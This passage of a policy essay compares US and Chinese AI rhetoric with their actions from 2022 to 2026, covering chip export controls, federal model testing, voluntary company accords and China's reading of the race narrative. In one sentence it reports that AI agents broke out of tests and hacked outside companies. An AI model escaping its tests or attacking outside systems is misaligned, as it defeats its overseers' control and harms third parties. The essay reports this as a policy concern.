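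It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session promised for November took place. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the new China-US Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13, but there is no comparable announcement for the AI session. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session, experts may have met quietly, or officials may have missed the date.

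Brookings warns that the United States and China could again send mismatched delegations, as they did to Geneva in 2024. Bessent, whose department handles finance, has been the main American voice on the new dialogue, so the risk this time may be that both delegations have too few people who know how to test a model.

### The Biden pattern, mostly reversed

Under Biden, the United States discussed shared risks at summits and talked about staying ahead of China mainly at home. The Trump administration used race rhetoric in New Delhi, and Trump told leaders in a Chinese city that he would not let anyone stifle American AI. Meanwhile, his officials arranged a dialogue, an emergency channel and possibly a rule on military AI with China.

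Trump only partly reversed Biden's approach. Biden also made narrow agreements with China, and the 2026 dialogue revived talks that his administration started in Geneva. Trump's delegation signed the New Delhi declaration alongside dozens of other countries. The larger changes were in what American officials told foreign audiences and which agreements they treated as important. Biden's officials put much of their effort into the summits and the network of safety institutes, while Bessent presented the agreements with Xi as achievements.

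There is a good case for limited agreements between the United States and China. They build nearly all of the best AI models, while most of the countries that signed in New Delhi do not build advanced models. Two governments can also agree on an emergency contact much faster than ninety can. The results are still likely to be modest. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

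A more hopeful interpretation, based on Farrell and Gibbons's model, is that the race rhetoric was for American voters and the administration made its real offers to Beijing in private. Trump's behavior in September fits this fairly well. In Ireland he talked about winning, and a few days later his officials negotiated the emergency channel.

This explanation fits November less well, because the administration did not keep the agreements quiet. Bessent praised the military AI agreement on American television. His party had just lost the midterm elections badly, and ABC News had reported in September that public concern about catastrophic risk from AI was growing, so the administration had little to fear from telling voters that it had agreed with Xi to keep humans in charge. In the same interview, Bessent also called for American companies to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models,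 which offered something to voters who wanted to win as well as those who wanted caution.

### What breaking each commitment would cost

None of the commitments made in 2025 and 2026 is a treaty, and the evidence that they exist is much stronger for some than for others.

| Commitment | Evidence for it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | Published text, signed by both countries | Some criticism, if anyone could show that a country had broken it |
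| Dialogue on AI | Separate summaries published by both governments | A visible failure to meet, and some annoyance in the other capital |
| Channel for AI incidents | The same two summaries | Almost nothing until an incident, then possibly a dangerous crisis |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Chinese Foreign Ministry account of an agreement to sign it | Little before anyone signs |
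| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview with NBC | None, because nobody defined them |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview with CNBC | Very little, because outsiders could rarely prove a breach |

The dialogue and the incident channel are the best documented of the commitments with China. Both governments described them in writing, in nearly the same words, and they are specific enough for an outsider to notice if nothing happens. The main American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The administration could disown it without asking anyone, and China could do the same with its own summary.

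The channel is also the only commitment that becomes more damaging to break over time. If Washington conceals a serious accident and Beijing discovers it, Chinese officials will have less reason to believe the next American warning, even if it is true. Both governments would then have lost something useful in an emergency. But neither gives up any AI capability by setting up the channel, so a government that intended to race as fast as possible would want one too. The channel is evidence that both governments fear an accident or a misunderstanding, though it gives very little indication of whether either would slow down.

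The promise about military decisions would be the most important restraint on the list if both governments had written it down and meant it, but so far it is known only from one official's account. It may also have changed little for the Americans, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither government can look inside the other's command centers to see whether an officer made a decision or merely confirmed one. Even a written promise would therefore need an agreed way to verify it, such as shared records of how each side tests its systems, before either side could safely rely on it.

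A published statement would still be better than none, as the Lima statement was, because each government would have to explain any later change in its policy. Trump and Xi could issue one as early as mid-December, when they expect to meet for a fourth time, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Reuters listed the business for that meeting as tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements among the three on energy and nuclear risks. If Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military AI as clearly as Bessent said, they could confirm it with a single sentence in a joint text from Miami.

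## Checking the words against what the government did

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the Biden and Trump administrations both restricted chip sales to China, at a large cost to American companies. In those four years, neither issued a rule that made an American developer delay an AI model.

In the table, "restraint" means an act that slowed American AI or could help the government slow it, and "competition" means an act that the government intended to slow China's AI. An act does not count as restraint just because an American company lost money. Export controls, for example, cost Nvidia sales, but those lost sales do not slow American AI and may even leave more chips for American developers.

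| Date | Act | Known cost, and who bore it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Licenses for selling China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | American chip and tool makers; Nvidia had warned that $400 million of one quarter's sales was at risk | Competition |
| October 17, 2023 | Wider controls that closed loopholes | The same companies; total unknown | Competition |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's order: developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests | Developers, in staff time | Weak restraint |
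| November 2023 onward | A federal institute to test models | Taxpayers, now $10 million a year | Support for restraint |
| December 2, 2024 | Controls on fast memory; 140 more organizations blacklisted | Tool and memory makers, some of them foreign; total unknown | Competition |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion" rule: licenses for AI chips in most of the world | American chip and cloud companies, had anyone enforced it | Competition |
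| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | None; developers no longer had to report | Less restraint |
| April 2025 | License required to sell China the H20 chip | Nvidia, a $4.5 billion charge | Competition |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 percent of the revenue | Possibly some of the American lead | Less competition |
| December 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed for 25 percent | Possibly more of the American lead | Less competition |
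| June 2, 2026 | Order inviting developers to show the government some models up to 30 days early | Developers who take part, possibly a short delay | Voluntary restraint |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies promise controls and outside audits | The companies; total unknown | Voluntary restraint |
| November 16, 2026 | Licenses for chips in five more countries, and for renting computing power to Chinese companies | Chip sellers and foreign data centers; total unknown | Competition |

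The list leaves out programs to speed up American AI, such as the Genesis Mission for AI in science, because they don't limit anyone.

### Chip controls under Biden

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad controls. A company needed a license to sell China any chip that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that had the same computing speed but needed no license because its connections to other chips were slower.

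BIS closed that gap in October 2023, fifteen days before the Bletchley summit. It removed the threshold for connections and relied mainly on a computing-power score, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Any data center chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a license, as did some weaker chips that packed a lot of computing into a small area. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) that the new rules kept the license requirement for all of China and would likely be updated at least once a year. China still signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit.

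The next large update came on December 2, 2024, eleven days after the safety institutes finished their meeting in San Francisco. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and extended its authority to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). BIS also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that American companies generally cannot supply without a license. The stated aim was to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and high-end computing, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

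Biden's officials issued two more rules in their last week. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with the checks expected of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The other, the diffusion rule, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It put India in the second tier that Kratsios later complained about in New Delhi.

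Trump's Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. But it formally rescinded the rule only on November 16, 2026, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). When Kratsios told his Indian hosts in February 2026 that Trump had repealed the rule, it had not yet been rescinded. India probably noticed no difference, although Commerce could in principle still have decided to enforce it.

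### The reporting duty and the testing institute

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 imposed the only federal requirement on frontier developers in the period. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government its plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the model's safety test results. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government itself. The order did not stop a company from releasing a model that had failed every safety test, as long as the company reported the results.

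The duty was therefore weak, but officials could have built on it, since a government has to know about a dangerous model before it can stop it. Trump ended the duty on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after the order was issued. That decision is better evidence of his administration's attitude than the refusal to sign in Paris three weeks later, because it removed an actual obligation.

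The institute that Harris announced in London still exists. It dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025 and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its foreign partners also dropped the word in December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names alone don't show that anyone stopped testing, and "measurement" describes the work fairly well.

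The institute's funding and staffing are more informative. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Nvidia's charge for the H20 alone was 450 times that annual budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The institute also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

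Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

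In 2025, Kratsios mocked the previous administration's limits around testing, so his new role might mean either that he now takes testing seriously or that he wants to control it. A larger budget and a return to publishing reports would suggest that he takes it seriously.

### Selling chips to a rival

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay below the export limits that BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for it anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. That summer the administration agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 too, and raised the government's share to 25 percent.

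The H200 is far better than the H20. It scores about 15,800 on the measure BIS uses, compared with 2,368 for the H20, and that is more than three times the level at which Biden's officials required a license. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting power, and cared about little else, would not have allowed the chip's sale to its only serious rival.

Commercial interests explain much of the decision to sell chips to China. Nvidia wanted the sales, the government took a share, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had argued that America would win by getting the world to use its technology. For an administration that sees the race as a contest for customers, selling chips to China is a way to compete.

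Bargaining also played a part. When the administration reversed itself on the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had tied the sales to a deal on magnets made from rare earths, a group of minerals whose processing China dominates. China still had that leverage in November 2026. Stan (2026) noted in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that a deadline for a minerals deal was approaching.

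The sales could also have reassured Beijing. Giving a rival useful technology is a sacrifice for a government that wants to dominate, so Beijing might have taken the H200 decision as a sign that Washington had more limited aims. But Trump charged for allowing the sales, and a government that simply wanted money or magnets would have made the same decision.

China has also bought few H200s. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November there was a "paucity of orders" for the chip because the Chinese were trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". If few chips were sold, the permission to sell them barely reduced the United States' lead and should not count for much as a concession. Bessent did not present it as one. He called the H200 a second-tier chip and credited Trump with a "very firm line" for not selling China anything better.

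### Three days before Shenzhen

The administration tightened the controls again on November 16, 2026, as Trump set off for China. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licenses to buy advanced chips, because the Commerce Department considers those countries more likely than most to pass the chips on to China. Data centers anywhere in the world also need a license to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

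Until then, a Chinese developer that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia. Reuters reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centers used by Chinese AI companies while Commerce delayed its replacement for the diffusion rule. So for well over a year, the administration talked constantly about beating China while leaving open one of the easiest ways around its own controls.

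The new rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which Commerce considers less of a security threat. Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers, is also one of its largest online retailers. If officials apply the exemption to whole companies instead of particular uses, the rule could miss some of the developers it was meant to slow.

The timing suggests bargaining, since Reuters pointed out that Trump often threatens or restricts Chinese technology before he meets Xi, but domestic politics explains it at least as well. Commerce was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Huang had resigned the week before over a relationship with an executive at one of Nvidia's partners in Singapore. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told Commerce to release it. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions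 ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described an administration divided over foreign chip sales, though Bessent played down the differences after the trip.

Bessent was therefore the main American spokesman on AI talks with China while his department was writing a rule to cut off China's computing power. The rule was consistent with what he had told an audience in New York six days earlier, that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. According to PTI's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026), Beijing called the rule "economic coercion" that ran against the two countries' common understandings. The meeting was friendly despite the dispute. Ng described Trump and Xi sharing a brief hug at the airport, and Trump telling Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem."

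### Looking for restraint in 2026

The best candidate for a federal measure that slows American companies is the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three stages:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense.
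2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

Trump ruled out a compulsory version in the same order by specifying that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. In May, he had canceled a signing event because he disliked an earlier text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). One earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

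Lawyers still took the order seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, and argued that a framework voluntary in form could have mandatory implications. That is plausible, because a company hoping for federal contracts may not feel free to refuse.

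Even so, the delay may be close to zero. A developer can share a model with the government while it finishes its own tests, and the waiting period falls before the release to trusted partners, which usually comes well before the public release. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, although the ministers in Seoul were just as worried about biological and chemical weapons.

Outsiders can't easily check what the government does with its access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent body can catch its mistakes. It proposed giving the job of assessing the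 tests to federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money.

Companies made more extensive written commitments in the September accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's findings. Trump also signed and praised the companies for "self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

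Congress did no better. By the end of 2026 it had not passed a law that would make a frontier developer wait for anything. In September John Kennedy, the Republican who had pressed witnesses for specific rules in 2023, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill called the AI Emergency Button Act, and another senator objected (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The bill's failure shows little about what most senators wanted, because any one senator can refuse unanimous consent. Talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

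### What the count shows

Costly acts of competition outnumbered those of restraint under both presidents. Biden's officials tightened the chip controls four times and imposed one reporting duty on developers, while Trump's tightened them twice and imposed no duties on developers.

The count is crude. The October 2023 rule mostly fixed problems in the October 2022 rule, so one could count Biden's four rounds as a single policy. The license requirement for the H20 blocked sales for only a few months, until the administration agreed to grant licenses. But combining related acts doesn't change the result, because the other column has so few entries.

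Trump's officials used race rhetoric far more than Biden's, at home and abroad, but did less to keep chips from China. They stopped enforcing one Biden rule, allowed sales that Biden had blocked, and waited until November 2026 to deal with rented computing power. Trump's rhetoric was a much better guide to his domestic policy than to his policy on chips, since he said he would remove rules on AI companies and he did.

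If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to do much harm, Biden's officials had little reason to hold one back, and their failure to do so is weak evidence of what they would have done with a dangerous one. Trump's officials have less of an excuse. By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked outside companies, and the heads of several leading developers were asking to slow down, but the administration still chose a voluntary accord.

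### Buying time

Some supporters of chip controls, including Amodei, see the controls as a safety measure because a longer American lead leaves more time for testing. The controls don't make American models safer by themselves, so the argument works only if someone uses the extra time for testing.

Trump canceled the May signing to protect the American lead in AI. An administration that valued the lead because it gave time for safety work would have been more willing to give up some of it. Still, thirty days of voluntary access is more than the administration offered in 2025, so it may be moving slowly in that direction.

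The official reasons for the controls don't support the safety argument either. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Some officials may privately have hoped to gain time for safety, but a foreign government had to judge the controls by the published reason.

China also can't tell the two motives apart by watching the controls, because a government that wants time for safety and a government that only wants to win would both restrict chips. In an example with invented figures, the first kind would restrict them 80 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. A Chinese analyst who began with a probability of 0.5 that Washington wanted time for safety would lower it only to 0.47 after seeing the controls. If Washington then made its own developers wait 60 days for tests, which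 the first kind of government would do 40 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, the estimate would rise to 0.88.

The controls still provide extra time, whatever China believes, as long as China doesn't respond by catching up faster. Chinese companies are already trying to replace American chips, but if Bessent's estimate is right, that will take years, and the controls could provide useful extra time before then.

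Secrecy makes the problem of motive worse. The NSA's threshold is classified, the White House had not released the testing framework a month after finishing it, and the institute no longer publishes its results. Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of which cyberattacks a model can carry out would be useful to criminals. But if the government persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model, officials in Beijing would probably never find out.

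## How China and other governments read the two messages

The day after Vance spoke in Paris, an AFP reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about his remarks on "authoritarian regimes" and the American refusal to sign. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China opposed drawing lines "along ideological difference" and stretching the concept of national security too far (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). He did not mention the refusal, although he could easily have contrasted the two countries. Earlier in the briefing, he had told Chinese state television that China's signature showed its "positive attitude" toward governing AI.

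Western writers often describe how the Chinese government sees American race rhetoric, but most are guessing based on China's interests. Chinese officials themselves have said less about it, and have protested American rules more than American speeches.

### What Chinese officials protested about

The Commission's call for a race to AGI seems to have drawn little attention in Beijing. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference the day after the report came out, reporters asked about Taiwan, Pakistan, Ukraine and a trial in Hong Kong, but not about the Commission, and spokesperson Lin Jian did not bring it up (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, 2024).

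Chinese state media covered the report the following week, mostly as a story about trade. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) mentioned the "Manhattan Project-like" program but gave more space to a proposal to end China's normal trade status. The only Chinese scholar quoted, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed only trade. The comments on the AI program came from an American, Anthony Moretti of Robert Morris University, who thought Washington was treating nearly all Chinese technology as a threat.

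On the day that article appeared, a reporter asked China's commerce ministry about rumors that Washington would blacklist as many as 200 Chinese chip companies. The spokesman, He Yadong, accused the United States of "abusing export control measures", according to the ministry's transcript, MOFCOM (2024). The Foreign Ministry had also complained about chip restrictions in its summary of the Geneva talks, and in November 2026 Beijing called the latest restrictions "economic coercion".

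Chinese officials do respond to Congress when a bill could hurt China. Earlier in November 2024, Bloomberg asked Lin about House Republicans who wanted to revoke China's trade status. He accused some American politicians of trying to drag trade relations back to the Cold War, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams certain US politicians* (2024). Beijing may therefore have paid little attention to the AGI proposal because it was only advice and would have done less immediate damage than a tariff.

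In these exchanges the officials objected to rules and bills, and none quoted a senator on the need to win an AI race. But spokespeople mostly answer what reporters ask, so a few briefings are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders read or worry about. An intelligence analyst in Beijing could have studied the Commission's report closely without anyone mentioning it in public.

By 2026, Chinese officials were responding directly to talk of a race. In June, Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in answer to a reporter's question that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". Global Times' *‘AI should not be owned by major countries’* (2026) presented this as a reply to hype in the Western media, not to anything an American official had said.

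China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, went further after Xi's visit in September. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him calling for "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race. He still wanted a race, but one "of catching up with one another", a position that suits China, which is behind.

### China's version of what Trump said

Chinese officials heard both American messages within hours of each other on September 24, 2026. Before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was and added, "That is China's position also." According to the Chinese summary of the meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. In the same summary, Xi called for the countries to prevent AI's misuse together and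 keep it under human control.

Each government thus attributed its own preferred position to the other. The White House had not published an account of the meeting by the next morning, so for a while the fullest official record of Trump's private remarks on AI came from Beijing.

Chinese officials almost certainly knew about the other message. That same week Trump had told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, and earlier in the month he had called fears about the technology a hoax. They may have believed his private remarks more than his public ones, as the earlier two-audience model allows. They may also have published the friendly remarks to make it awkward for him to disown them. The summary fits both explanations, so it does not show which message they believed.

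Beijing also avoided a quarrel over Trump's new name for AI. A spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The White House had reported an agreement to use "super intelligence". The spokesperson did not go that far, but did not contradict the White House's account.

### Is China racing?

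Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the race began as a largely Western story. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concludes that the story of China and the United States competing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out what the underlying scenario assumes, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could eventually hold its lead indefinitely. He thinks AI might plausibly reach such a point, but he disagrees with the claim that China's government is trying to get there first.

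Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target (*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*). The leaders want AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project and concluded that the race to AGI was "being run between U.S. companies".

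Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's coauthors, adds evidence from Chinese planning documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state program to build AGI would probably need.

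The article also describes how Americans used the story. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the Commission used the same comparison when it asked Congress for an American program.

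There is a good deal of evidence on the other side:

- China's leaders set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 themselves, in the 2017 plan, and Xi has told officials to occupy the "high ground" in the technology. American companies didn't invent either statement.
- The state spends heavily on the industry. In 2024 it set up a third national fund for chips, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.
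- Some Chinese companies do want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said so, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive made it the company's primary objective.
- In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Most of this evidence supports the weaker claim that China is competing hard in AI. A chip fund would help a country building AGI, but it would also help one that makes cars and phones and cannot rely on American suppliers. Distillation shows that companies want to stay close to the American frontier, but they could want that just to sell a good, cheap product, and copying alone would not put them ahead.

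The Commission's staff now describe a different contest from the one in its 2024 recommendation. In the staff paper *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) argues that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI, models that anyone may download and adapt. Chinese companies charge far less than their competitors, so more people use their models, which helps the companies improve them. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. This is a serious challenge to American companies, but it is a race for users and industrial strength.

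The argument that China is not racing is weakest where it infers intentions from spending. An article in Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including from its share sale, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains in the same article that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money, so staking everything on scale would make little sense for them. If that is why they spend less, China might race once it had the chips.

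Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably right about the Chinese government's aims at the time he wrote, and nobody has since published good evidence of a secret program. But his account of where the story came from is too one-sided. American fears rose sharply in 2017 because Beijing announced that it meant to lead the world in AI, though it did not mention building superintelligence.

### How talk could start a race

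Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States could push China into a race to superintelligence. China does not yet appear to be racing, they write, but "may feel compelled to do so" if the American story of a race takes hold. They see three dangers in such a race: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and both countries might neglect safety and lose control of what they built.

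A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose China most wants both countries to be careful and least wants to be careful alone. The numbers are invented and represent how much China values each outcome.

| | The United States is careful | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China is careful | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

If Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the United States will be careful, being careful is worth 2.8 to China on average and racing is worth 2.7. If race rhetoric lowers that estimate to 60 percent, the values become 2.4 and 2.6, and China races. Its goals are the same, but its trust in Washington has fallen below two thirds, the level at which both choices are worth the same.

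In this example, rhetoric would make no difference if Beijing already put the chance at 30 percent, because it would be racing anyway. If Beijing valued winning alone at 5 instead of 3, it would race whatever Washington said. Rhetoric can start a race only if China's leaders prefer mutual caution and are close to undecided about the United States.

Rendall and colleagues offer no Chinese evidence that this is happening. They cite a 2024 American magazine essay for the claim that China may feel compelled to race. Chinese leaders have also faced chip controls since October 2022 and watched American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, so a senator's remarks may have little further effect on them. American actions have been mixed, though, since Trump also allowed sales of the H200 chip to China.

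The best evidence that the rhetoric matters in China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Sacks's account, reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

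The complaint is second-hand, and the speaker had a reason to blame Washington, but the effect it describes is plausible, and diplomatic summaries would miss it. American race rhetoric could help Chinese officials who dislike safety rules win arguments against those who want them, which would do harm even if it didn't change Xi's mind. In the Senate, Ted Cruz similarly used China to argue against regulation.

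Rendall and colleagues propose that Washington reassure Beijing by sharing its safety research, as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would be a weak signal, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system, and so even a government determined to win would have reason to share. It would still be worth doing, since it could prevent an accident whatever Beijing thought of the motive.

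### The same test for Beijing

China also has a domestic message and a summit message, and it delivered both in 2025. In April Xi urged the Politburo to master advanced chips and foundational software. In July Premier Li Qiang announced a global AI governance plan at the Shanghai conference. According to The Wire China, the plan called for "global solidarity", common technical standards, and safe and controllable AI.

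| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| At home | A race for "global dominance" | Mastery of chips and software, and leadership by 2030 |
| Abroad | Safety statements under Biden, and open opposition to global rules under Trump | Cooperation, wider access and a leading role for the UN |
| Binding rules at home | A duty to report on the largest models, which Trump ended | Security assessments and filings for generative AI |
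| What the message abroad would cost | Little under Biden, and some goodwill under Trump | Little, since China is behind and wants access to American technology |

Xi and Li belong to the same government and spoke within three months of each other, so the comparison is fair. Their statements don't contradict each other, because a country can make its own chips and still want common standards. Xi also warned of AI's risks in the April session. The Biden administration's two messages were compatible in much the same way.

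Beijing's calls for cooperation also serve its interests. China would gain from any arrangement that loosened chip controls, and it would have more allies in talks led by the UN. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said at a side event in Paris that governing AI safety should rise above geopolitics, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She could be sincere, but her speech can't establish Beijing's motives, because a government that cared only about catching up would have sent someone to say the same thing.

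The political scientist Di Dongsheng has been much blunter in Chinese. His essay *China's AI Strategy*, translated by the newsletter Sinification, urges Beijing to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Its title borrows Mao Zedong's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. The proposal is close to the American export program that Kratsios advertised in New Delhi. Di doesn't speak for the Chinese government, just as the Commission doesn't speak for the White House. Beijing mostly avoided treating the Commission's AGI proposal as White House policy, and it would be a mistake for readers in Washington to treat Di's essay as Chinese policy.

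China's domestic rules are better evidence of its willingness to restrain AI companies than its speeches are. China requires companies to submit to security assessments, which can delay a product, and no American administration has imposed anything similar. The rules show that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, but because they also enforce political censorship, they don't show that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe. Beijing also has not published a threshold at which it would stop a dangerous model.

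Both China and the United States have voiced ambition at home and cooperation abroad. Under Biden, the gap between the two messages was about the same size in each country. Since 2025 China's gap has arguably been wider, because Trump's officials talk about winning both at home and abroad, while Chinese diplomats use that language mostly at home.

### How audiences treat a rival's words

Researchers know more about how people judge their own leaders' tough talk than about how they judge a rival's. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China, published in 2019, on territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents read differing accounts of the Chinese government's statements and then said whether they approved of how it had handled the dispute. They disapproved more when the government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but vague tough talk raised approval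 even when no action followed.

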